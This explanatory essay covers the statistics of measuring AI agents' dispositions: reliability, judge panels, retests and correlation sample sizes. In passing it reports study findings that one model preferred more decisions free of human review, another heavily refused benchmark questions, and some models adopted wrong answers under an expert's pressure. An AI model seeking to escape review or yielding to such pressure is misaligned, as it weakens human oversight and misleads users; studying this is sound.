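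Researchers don't draw agent tasks at random. They invent them or take them from benchmarks that other people invented. The calculated reliability therefore applies to tasks like those in the study, though it may be unclear which tasks count as similar. If the study's tasks resemble one another more than the situations in which people will use the agent, the estimate of I will be too low and the reliability too high. Treating the tasks as fixed would not help, because the conclusion would then apply only to those tasks.

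### Why variants count for less

Researchers can easily turn one scenario into many by changing names, amounts or wording. The variants share most of the original scenario's peculiarities, so their model-by-task terms are not independent, and dividing I by the number of prompts overstates the study's precision.

The correction is to divide I into a part that belongs to the scenario and a part that belongs to the particular version. Say that 1.6 of the interaction variance of 2 belongs to the scenario and 0.4 to the version. Four scenarios in five versions each make 20 prompts, and their interaction term is 1.6/4 + 0.4/20 = 0.42. Twenty separate tasks would have had a term of 0.10. Since 2/0.42 is 4.8, the 20 prompts carry about as much information as five separate tasks, and with six runs of each the reliability is 0.68 where 20 separate tasks would have given 0.87. (The four block-building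 tasks of Everitt and colleagues raise a similar doubt, since all of them take place in one small world of blocks.)

How much versions differ has to be measured. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, counted how many brands language models named when asked for recommendations. With five runs per question, the counts distinguished 250 different questions with a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of one question about gifts, put to Google's Gemini, the reliability was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The versions produced such similar answers that run error hid most of the differences between them. Five versions are very few, and these figures measure differences between questions rather than between models. They still fit the expectation that a reworded prompt samples little new behaviour.

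Tasks from one benchmark can be related in the same way, because they share a format, tools and a grading method. Hardy and colleagues modelled this with nine agent benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, customer service and other work. They estimated that a ranking of models meant to hold across such settings would have a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number were spread over all nine. Running the nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, whereas running about 14 tasks from each would cost an estimated $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. These figures apply only to success, but the same reasoning applies to dispositions, because any advantage or habit that a model shows in only one benchmark averages out across several.

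### The same problem in the study of personality

Psychologists faced this problem with people before anyone tested language models. Through much of the twentieth century, they expected a conscientious or sociable person to behave that way in most situations, and tested this by correlating behaviour in one situation with behaviour in another. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed the results and found the correlations low. Readers took from it a rule of thumb that such correlations rarely exceed about 0.30.

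*Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes an early study in which Theodore Newcomb collected daily records of 51 boys at a summer camp in the 1920s to see whether some were consistently more outgoing than others. He recorded their behavior in 21 situations, including how much a boy talked at the table and how much time he spent alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb so much that he moved to another branch of psychology.

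Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is too small a sample of anyone's behaviour, and that researchers should average over many. By the Spearman-Brown formula, with a mean correlation of 0.14, the average over 21 situations has a reliability of 2.94 / 3.8 = 0.77. If Newcomb had added up his records, he would probably have found a fairly dependable ordering of the boys. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) found the same pattern in people's feelings, using reports from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but each person's average tended to be stable over time and consistent across situations.

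Low correlations between single situations are therefore compatible with reliable averages, and Mischel accepts that people differ in their averages on almost any dimension. But aggregation cannot make behaviour in one particular situation predictable. The correlation between an average over N tasks and a single new task is √r × √reliability. At r = 0.3, ten tasks give 0.49, and the limit with infinitely many is 0.55. At Newcomb's 0.14, the limit is 0.37. A company that wants to know whether an agent will ask before deleting files in its own system would do better to test the agent on that task. It would learn only a little from the agent's average caution elsewhere, even if that average were perfectly reliable.

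Averaging also discards information that may matter. Mischel imagines two people with the same average level of aggression. One bullies those beneath him and is friendly to those with power over him, and the other does the reverse. If each pattern recurs, the two people really do differ, but in the formula that difference is part of I, which averaging removes. We also can't tell what an average measures from its reliability. The answering habit that Meyer and colleagues found in questionnaires would remain however many questions were averaged, if they all pointed the same way.

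The human figure of 0.30 is no substitute for measuring r in language models, which may be more or less consistent than people across situations. There is some reason to expect inconsistency. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found that an unpleasant but irrelevant story placed before a clear moral choice lowered one small model's probability of acting morally by more than 30% on average.

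### A single judge creates another ceiling

Having too few tasks puts a ceiling on reliability, and so can anything else a study keeps constant, such as the harness. Hardy and colleagues had 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, but only two harnesses. They estimated that an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the test's model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

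Judges are another. Some dispositions need none, since software can count how often an agent checked its work. Whether a plan was careful, on the other hand, depends on somebody's reading of the transcript. A judge who is equally strict with every model does not disturb the ranking. A judge who likes the way one model writes does, and if J is the variance of such model-by-judge terms and K the number of judges, then

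reliability = M / (M + I/N + J/K + E/(N × R))

The formula leaves out variation in how a judge reacts to a particular model on a particular task, a term that shrinks as tasks or judges are added. Adding tasks or runs does not reduce J/K, because it contains neither N nor R. If J is 0.5 in the earlier example, the reliability with 120 tasks and one judge drops from 0.94 to 0.64, and adding more tasks cannot raise it above 0.67. Using three judges with the same 120 tasks raises it to 0.81.

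Anand measured this ceiling in practice. The study tested 14 language models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. The systems answered open-ended prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are public tests of chat models, and from a fourth set that Anand had selected because systems' scores differed widely on it. Nine language models each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5, which produced about 350,000 judgments.

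Three of the nine judges were included to test the method. One was deliberately weak, one was an outdated model of the kind that older papers used, and one was a copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand therefore treats the six current models as the main panel. The ceilings below are for a single judge with unlimited prompts. The last two columns give the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts.

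| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The ceiling exists whichever judges the researcher includes, but its height depends heavily on that choice. Under a single judge, none of the four sets of prompts reaches 0.8 when the estimate is based on all nine judges, but three do when it is based on the six. The estimates are also less precise than their three decimal places suggest. For MT-Bench with six judges, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether one good judge could reach 0.8 there.

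These ceilings are probably too high for a claim about models, because Anand counted each combination of a model and a prompt configuration as a separate system. On MT-Bench, the configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems. For ranking the models themselves, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. Similar models are even harder to tell apart. Among ten frontier models, differences between systems made up 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.5% in the full set.

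### Better questions for the judge

The instructions given to judges can affect reliability more than the number of judges does. Anand repeated the MT-Bench part of the study with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, prompts and eight judges, the single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 prompts fell from 18 to 3.

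As the target reliability approaches the ceiling for one judge, many more prompts are needed to make up for not adding judges. Under MT-Bench's own instructions, a reliability of 0.75 takes two judges with 30 prompts or one judge with 77, and 0.78 takes three judges with 30 prompts or one judge with 209. One judge cannot reach 0.8 with any number of prompts.

The largest change came from asking judges to choose between two answers. In this *pairwise* version, four judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. The judges disagreed so little about which systems were better that the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986. Only 11 systems had complete data, but the lower end of the 95% interval, 0.934, is still above every single-judge ceiling that Anand found for scores under the nine-judge panel. Part of the effect came from including some weak models from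 2023, but without them the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974.

Pairwise judging also introduces a bias toward the answer shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. Anand's study therefore showed judges each pair in both orders, and a study that asks judges which of two agents acted more cautiously should do the same. But Anand's judges rated the quality of answers, and they might agree less about caution, which people define in different ways. A study of a disposition therefore needs its own small pilot in which several judges score the same transcripts.

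### What more judges cannot fix

A judge's strictness changes absolute figures, such as the share of transcripts in which an agent behaved safely, but not rankings. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied this with AILuminate, a test of whether models reply safely. Three judges rated 141 replies. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no general effect.

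Adding more replies makes an ordinary confidence interval narrower but does not correct for how strict the judges are. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals therefore contained the true value less often as the sample grew. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the original design. Adding two more versions and repeating each judgment eight times cut it by a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

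More judges help only to the extent that their errors differ. If every judge makes the same mistake about a model, the mistake counts towards M and raises the reliability. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family. A second copy of one judge, reached through another provider, added almost nothing, so several copies of one model are close to a single judge.

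Mixing families may not be enough either. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 leading models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with one another much more than with trained human raters, and combining their ratings did not make them match how much the pupils learned any better. Anand found a milder form of the problem with news summaries that experts had also rated. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts' ordering rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

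Using human raters does not remove the ceiling. Relative to the size of the differences between systems, three experts rating the same summaries disagreed about the systems considerably more than the language models did. Human ratings are still worth collecting for a sample of transcripts, because comparing models' ratings with one another cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

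## Retesting under new wordings and new model versions

More runs, tasks and judges make a score more precise for the week researchers collected it. A claim that a disposition is stable also covers later dates, other wordings and perhaps later model versions, so testing it requires a second measurement.

### Four kinds of retest

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that determine how it responds. Researchers use the word "retest" whether or not the weights and the prompt stay the same, but the possible conclusions differ:

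| What the researcher tests again | Claim it can test | What a changed score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same prompt | The behaviour repeats | Run error, or a change in the server, tools or judge |
| Same weights, reworded prompt or added context | The behaviour survives changes that should not matter | Sensitivity to wording, or a sensible response to new information |
| Same product name, later date | Users of the product still get the same behaviour | Any of the above, or new weights |
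| Named successor | A developer's models resemble one another | The successor is a different model |

Lin distinguishes *parallel-forms reliability*, which is agreement between prompts with the same meaning, from test-retest reliability. Added context is harder to classify. The sentence "It is a Tuesday" should not affect whether an agent asks before deleting files, but "There is no backup" should. Researchers therefore have to decide before the test which additions should not change the behaviour.

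A provider can also replace the weights behind a product name without announcing it. Lin lists these updates among the reasons other researchers cannot replicate a study. If the score changes after a silent update, the disposition may have been stable in the old weights, but nobody can now test them.

A named successor has new weights by definition, and usually new training data and methods. It resembles its predecessor because the same developer made both, often from similar material. Testing the successor is therefore a poor way to find out whether the older model's dispositions are stable. If both models are cautious, that is evidence about the developer's methods, and a reckless successor would not show that the older model's caution was unstable. Lin adds that researchers may first need evidence that a test measures the same thing in both versions.

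### Change in the average and change in the ordering

Suppose four models each have 20 chances to ask for permission. The table shows how many times each asks in a first test and in two possible retests.

| Model | First test | Retest 1 | Retest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 8 | 5 |

In retest 1, every model asks three more times than in the first test, which raises the average by 60%. The correlation with the first test and the ICC for consistency are both 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.60. In retest 2, the average is the same as in the first test, but the correlation is zero and model A now asks more often than model D.

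A claim that one model is more cautious than another depends on the ordering, so it survives retest 1 and fails in retest 2. A claim that model A rarely asks depends on the level, and either retest could undermine it. A study of a single model can detect only a change in level. (A correlation can also fall simply because the models have become more alike.)

### Personality questionnaires in new contexts

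Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a personality questionnaire to four language models and to two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running GPT-4o-mini. The systems answered once without any context and again after a prompt that placed them somewhere, such as a bar or an office, and in a life event, such as a divorce. The study reports ICCs for five of the six systems, both for a single administration of the questionnaire and for the average of several:

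| System | Single, no context | Single, with context | Averaged, no context | Averaged, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Context lowered every figure. The single-administration columns show the size of the drop better than the averages do, because the averages with and without context may combine different numbers of runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the averages without context are all consistent with five administrations, while those with context are consistent with about three to five, depending on the system. GPT-4o-mini's answers were also much less repeatable on its own than inside AutoGen, so repeatability depends on the harness as well as the model.

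Two features of the study probably make the figures too high. Yu and colleagues automatically re-ran assessments whose averaged ICC fell below 0.8, which removed the least consistent results. The prompt with context also included each system's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, which gave the repeats a common starting point.

Even an accurate ICC of this kind would not show that a trait stays stable when the context changes, because it compares repeats within one context. AutoGen had the highest single-administration ICC with context, 0.91, but it was consistently giving changed answers: in several locations its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points on a scale with a maximum of 60. The prompt had told the systems to immerse themselves fully in the situation, so some of the change may come from following that instruction. Yu and colleagues calculated each ICC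 within one system, so the ICCs also don't show whether the systems kept the same rank order.

### Retests in two languages

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires (157 items) five times in Chinese and five times in English. Retest ICCs within each language were high for most models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so.

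These ICCs compare items within one model, so they don't show whether models differ. A second analysis by Shao and colleagues bears on that question. They trained classifiers on four of the five runs to identify which model gave a set of answers, then tested them on the fifth. Given the models' answers as input, the classifiers named the right model about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on one language and tested on the other, the best classifier reached 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English.

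Each model therefore has a recognisable pattern of answers that partly survives translation. That pattern need not consist of the traits named in the questionnaires, since classifiers given only which items a model had left unanswered were still right about 67–78% of the time. In Chinese, the models' average scores tended to be higher on loyalty and respect for authority and lower on fairness and agreeableness. The models left 9.5% of items unanswered in Chinese and 17.2% in English, although the software presented an item up to five times before recording a missing answer.

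Shao and colleagues also tried a slightly different version of the instructions. Some models' scores changed more than others, and the two GPT-5.4 models changed relatively little. But the researchers used the first wording in April 2026 and the second in June, and they acknowledge that the providers may have changed the models in between. Running the first wording again in June would have helped separate the effect of the wording from the effect of model updates. Comparing its April and June scores would show changes that the wording could not have caused. Any difference between the two wordings in June would be much less likely to come from an update.

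### Measuring a model's attitude to risk

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tests one disposition under many wordings and in several model generations. A model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 points or nothing with equal probability. The gamble has an *expected value* of 10 points, the average it would pay over many plays. The sure payment varies from 5 to 15 points, and the researchers present each of the eleven amounts 50 times, for 550 choices.

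They then fit a curve to the choices:

probability of taking s sure points = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

The *certainty equivalent*, −a/b, is the sure number of points at which this probability is 50%. If a is −16 and b is 2, the certainty equivalent is 8. The model takes 7 sure points 12% of the time and 9 sure points 88% of the time. It is risk-averse because it gives up two points of expected value to avoid the gamble.

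In this design, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because it gambles when offered 9 sure points and usually takes the sure points when offered 10. Any model that switches between 9 and 10 gets the same score. The test can therefore miss changes in attitude to risk smaller than one point, which can make a model look steadier than it is.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured steadiness across repeats by simulating 2,000 new sets of answers from the observed proportions and calculating the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent. The simulation draws on only one observed set of answers, so it captures run error but not change from one week to another.

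The researchers applied the method to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, whether the sure payments appeared together or separately, and whether the model reasoned in writing first. Later generations and larger models were generally more consistent across repeats and across these variations, with a few exceptions among the smaller models.

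Later models were also closer to risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of the full-size model was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller models changed less steadily. The "mini" model rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and the smallest model fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a point of neutrality. A model's score would have been a poor predictor of its successor's.

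Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four newer models on 37 rewritten prompts, in styles from legal language to film noir, and on about 30 prompts with one added sentence, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. The standard deviation across repeats was 0.002 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was the least steady of the four in their table, although they describe it as "substantially more stable" than the others. Its certainty equivalent moved by up to 1.46 points with the format of the test, compared with at most 0.19 for the other three. For the rewritten prompts and added sentences, the table covers only the 80% of results that varied least, so a few wordings could have had larger effects.

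### Shifts with stakes, beneficiary and domain

Models that answered one gamble consistently did not always show the same attitude to risk in others. One version used dollars and scaled all the payoffs up together, raising the expected value from $10 to $10 million. The *risk premium*, the share of expected value that a model gives up to avoid the gamble, stayed within 4 percentage points of zero for Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick. It rose from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

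The average premium changed, but the models' ordering mostly held. Premiums at the lowest and highest stakes correlate at about 0.95 across the six models if Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick are counted as zero at both levels. A company that tested these models with small sums would have ranked them about right but underestimated how cautious four of them are at high stakes.

The ordering held less well when the beneficiary changed. Using the gamble over points again, the researchers told nine models to choose for themselves, for a human or for another AI. The certainty equivalents were:

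| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

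From the first column to the second, the average falls from 9.59 to 8.97, and the correlation across models is 0.44. With nine models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.31 to 0.86, so the data hardly constrain how well the ordering carries over. Five of the nine models scored exactly 9.50 for themselves, which leaves little ordering to carry over. Sonnet 5 was the most cautious model with dollars, yet it was neutral here for every beneficiary. (The two experiments also used different prompts, so the currency may not be the reason.)

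Models became even more cautious when the points had a use. The researchers told them that points would determine the number of computer chips an AI received, how strongly training-like "steering" pushed it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a human got. Twenty comparisons showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards the guaranteed points. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model that did not respond at all to the points having a use.

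### Profiles across 21 situations

Mikaelson and colleagues then combined eight versions of the points game with 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a pension fund or a crop for a region in drought. Since a scenario's numbers can affect how cautious a model is, they also gave each model 16 bare gambles with different stakes and spreads. They used its responses to predict how it would respond to a scenario's numbers alone, and attributed the rest of its response to the scenario.

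Only the pension fund scenario made a clear difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no scenario made a clear difference for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios, most of all when the choice concerned its own autonomy. In one reply it preferred a guarantee of making 14 in 100 decisions without human review to an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. None of the eight points games clearly moved Opus 5 from its baseline. The earlier difference of 1.12 points between choosing for itself and for a human is only about 6% of the gamble's 20-point range.

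No model was clearly risk-averse in some situations and clearly risk-seeking in others. This modestly supports a general tendency, especially in Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which leaned cautious in most situations. But how cautious Opus 5 was varied so much between situations that its average would poorly predict its behavior in any one of them. In the earlier formula, this variation corresponds to a large model-by-task component.

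The study also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. Scenarios clearly changed the choices in 65 of 131 usable results for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. Most of the drop came from the Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Llama 4 and GLM-5.2 were more sensitive than their predecessors to the size and spread of a bare gamble.

The researchers left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the comparison because it refused so many questions, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had refused none of 17,750. Opus 5.5 refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Scoring only the questions it answered would have compared a selected part of its behaviour with all of Opus 5's.

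### Does steadiness come from a rule?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models answer more consistently because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. The calculation gives the same result under any wording, so the consistency would not reflect a settled attitude to risk.

Several results fit this. Early models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw the sure payments together or reasoned in writing first, both of which make the calculation easier. On the bare gambles, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at the first sure payment below the expected value, regardless of the stakes or the spread. A model with a settled dislike of risk should have demanded a larger premium as the spread grew.

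The researchers conclude that steadiness under rewording comes from having one clear rule, which need not be to maximise expected value. Models were risk-averse in scenarios where a bad outcome had a stated and drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, yet rewording these scenarios moved the models' certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range of sure payments. In three scenarios without such a consequence, models were also risk-averse, but the shifts were 0.15 to 0.24.

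Most of the older models could already calculate expected values, so learning to do so does not explain why newer models were steadier. Two judge models examined the reasoning in 13,538 answers that went against the expected value. Most of the older models stated an expected value in at least 93% of their answers of this kind, and it was rarely wrong, but they let details of the scenario outweigh it. Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence is indirect, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice.

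The dollar experiment is also hard to explain this way. Its prompt stated the expected value, so the models had nothing to calculate, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still became more cautious as the stakes rose. The rule accounts well for small, bare gambles but less well for large sums.

A rule that a model applies consistently is still a disposition, but the consistency does not show that the model has a latent attitude to risk that would also govern tasks without stated odds. An agent about to overwrite a database, for example, receives no list of payoffs and probabilities. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do. A direct test would measure the same models on both kinds of task and check whether they rank in the same order on each.

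### A retest procedure

The researcher first fixes everything that could change unnoticed. Many providers offer dated versions of a model, and the researcher should request one by its full identifier instead of a general product name. Lin recommends recording the provider, version, date and sampling settings and keeping the exact prompts and raw outputs. For agents, the same applies to the harness, the tools and the files the agent works on. If a model acts as judge, its version must stay fixed too.

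Before the first test, researchers should fix the tasks, the scoring rules and a list of rewordings that should not affect the results. In the retest, they should run the original wording as well as the new ones, so that they can separate the effect of the date from the effect of the wording. They should count refusals and missing answers separately. Re-running a test because its results disagree would hide the variation that the retest is meant to measure.

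To compare a model with its successor, the researcher tests both in the same week, alternating runs between them. Suppose the old model asked for permission in 40% of runs in March and 46% in September, when the new model asked in 55%. The difference between the versions is 9 points. Comparing the new model with the March figure would give 15 points, but 6 of those come from run error or from something that changed between March and September. Testing both versions together is possible only while the provider still offers the old model.

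An open-weight model run on the researcher's own computer is a useful control because nobody else can update it. If its score changes between two test dates by more than run-to-run error can explain, the cause is the harness, tools or judge. If its score stays the same while that of a commercial model with an unchanged name changes, an unannounced update to the commercial model is the more likely explanation.

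A researcher who retests several models reports the change in their average score and the correlation between the two occasions, each with an uncertainty interval. Scores for old and new versions belong in separate columns, with one pair per family, because the correlation between them measures how closely developers' new models resemble their predecessors. Pooling the versions as if they were independent models would count each family twice.

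## How many models are needed to correlate two tasks

The simplest test of cross-task consistency is to average each model's runs on each of two tasks and correlate the averages across models. Each model provides one pair of averages, so the sample size is the number of models, no matter how many runs the study collects.

### Why runs cannot stand in for models

Suppose eight models attempt the blocks and invoice tasks 100 times each, and their average scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.7. To get a larger sample, a researcher could pair each model's first blocks run with its first invoice run, its second with its second, and so on, for 800 pairs. If run error makes up half the variance of single runs, those pairs correlate at about 0.35. The usual formula then gives a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.41, which looks like very strong evidence of a correlation.

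Pairing a model's individual runs on the two tasks is arbitrary because every run starts afresh. A model's first run on blocks has no special connection to its first run on invoices, and shuffling each model's runs would give much the same correlation. All the evidence of a link between the tasks therefore comes from the eight pairs of averages.

This is the pseudoreplication Lin warns against. Repeated replies from one model may be independent draws from its output, but they are not independent in the way different people's replies are.

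### How precise a correlation is

The standard interval for a correlation uses a transformation that Ronald Fisher devised. The researcher converts the observed correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The researcher then takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of z and converts both ends back.

With r = 0.7 and eight models, z is 0.87 and the standard error is 1/√5 = 0.45. The interval for z runs from −0.01 to 1.74, which corresponds to correlations from about 0 to 0.94. With r = 0.3 and 80 models, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.49. The second correlation is much weaker, but there is better evidence that it exists because its interval excludes zero.

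According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the method is a large-sample approximation. It assumes that the pairs of scores are independent and follow a bivariate normal distribution. Rates clustered near 0% or 100% do not follow that distribution. *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* reports that z tends to be slightly too large, and gives a correction with an extra term for samples of ten or fewer. An interval from eight models is therefore only a rough guide.

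The same transformation gives the number of models needed for 80% power at the two-sided 5% level:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)²

Here z is calculated from the true correlation the researcher wants to detect. A study needs about 85 models to detect a correlation of 0.3, 29 for 0.5 and 14 for 0.7. The next table shows what a study can detect with a given number of models.

| Models | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.5 | True correlation detected with 80% power |
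|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.32 to 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 53 | 0.27 to 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.20 |

Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With eight models, a correlation must reach 0.71 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.5, every significant positive result is more than 40% too high. Hedge and colleagues warn that published correlations can be too high on average when journals prefer significant findings, even though noise lowers the typical correlation.

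### Noise shrinks the correlation

Run error makes each model's average on a task imprecise, which weakens the correlation between tasks. Krajcsi gives Charles Spearman's formula for the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2)

Reliability here means how well a score reflects a model's behaviour on a single task, so the model-by-task term counts as true variance rather than error. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both tasks have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which raises the number of models needed to detect it from about 20 to about 85.

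The table gives approximate numbers of models for 80% power when both tasks have the same reliability.

| True correlation | Reliability 1 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.6 | Reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 134 | 240 | 347 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 47 | 85 | 124 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 32 | 59 | 85 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 23 | 43 | 62 |

Hedge and colleagues calculated some of these figures with specialised software, and their results are at most one model lower. A reliability of 0.6 counts as good by some common standards, yet it roughly triples the number of models needed.

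Running each task more times reduces the number of models needed. In the earlier example with variances of 1, 2 and 6, one run per task gives an expected correlation of 0.11, and a study needs about 630 models. Six runs per task raise the expected correlation to 0.25 and reduce the number of models to 124, and 30 runs reduce it to 79. Even with unlimited runs, a study would need 69 models, because the expected correlation cannot exceed 1/3. Since new runs are usually much easier to obtain than new models, adding runs is well worthwhile until the number of models needed approaches that limit.

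Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This corrects the size of the estimate but adds no information. If 80 models give a correlation of 0.3 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.6 and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.98, even without allowing for error in the reliabilities.

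Hedge and colleagues correlated laboratory measures of self-control in about 100 people. The correction raised the correlation between one pair of tasks from 0.52 to 0.90. It also made several weak correlations large enough to pass the usual threshold for significance, though they caution against using corrected values for significance tests. The corrected correlations were not all consistent with a single trait. A measure of how fast people can stop an action correlated at 0.26 with errors on another task and at −0.31 with the slowdown in responses on that same task.

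### When models become alike

Correlations can also fall because the models differ less from one another, even if every score is precise. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, while the arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. The score is how much longer people take when the arrows conflict. Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart. In one sample, the typical measurement error was 15 milliseconds for the score, compared with 24 and 32 milliseconds for the two reaction times used to calculate it. Yet the score's reliability was only 0.40, compared with 0.74 and 0.66 for the reaction times, because subtracting one time from the other had removed most of the differences between people. The same can happen when researchers subtract a baseline from an agent's score.

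Training can make language models more alike. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once as written and once with a confident expert's claim that a wrong option was right. A small Qwen model adopted the wrong answer 94% of the time and GPT-5 did so 4% of the time. Among the advanced models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was at most 11%. The test measures each model's rate precisely, since 1,302 questions give a rate of 11% a standard error of less than one percentage point. But a study of only advanced models would have to detect a correlation from differences of a few percentage points between models.

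A narrow range of models weakens the correlation between two tasks even without run error. In that case, the correlation is M / (M + I), where M is the variance of the models' general tendencies and I is the variance of the model-by-task terms. If M is 2 and I is 1, the correlation is 0.67. If training then makes the models more alike in general caution, so that M falls to 0.5 while I stays at 1, the correlation drops to 0.33, and the number of models needed rises from about 16 to 69. If the model-by-task variance shrank in proportion to M, the correlation would stay the same, but any run error would make up a larger share of the variance in scores. *PARROT* cites Syco-bench, which found correlations below 0.3 between several tests of whether models flatter or agree with users. Separate tendencies, noise or a narrow range of models could each produce such low correlations.

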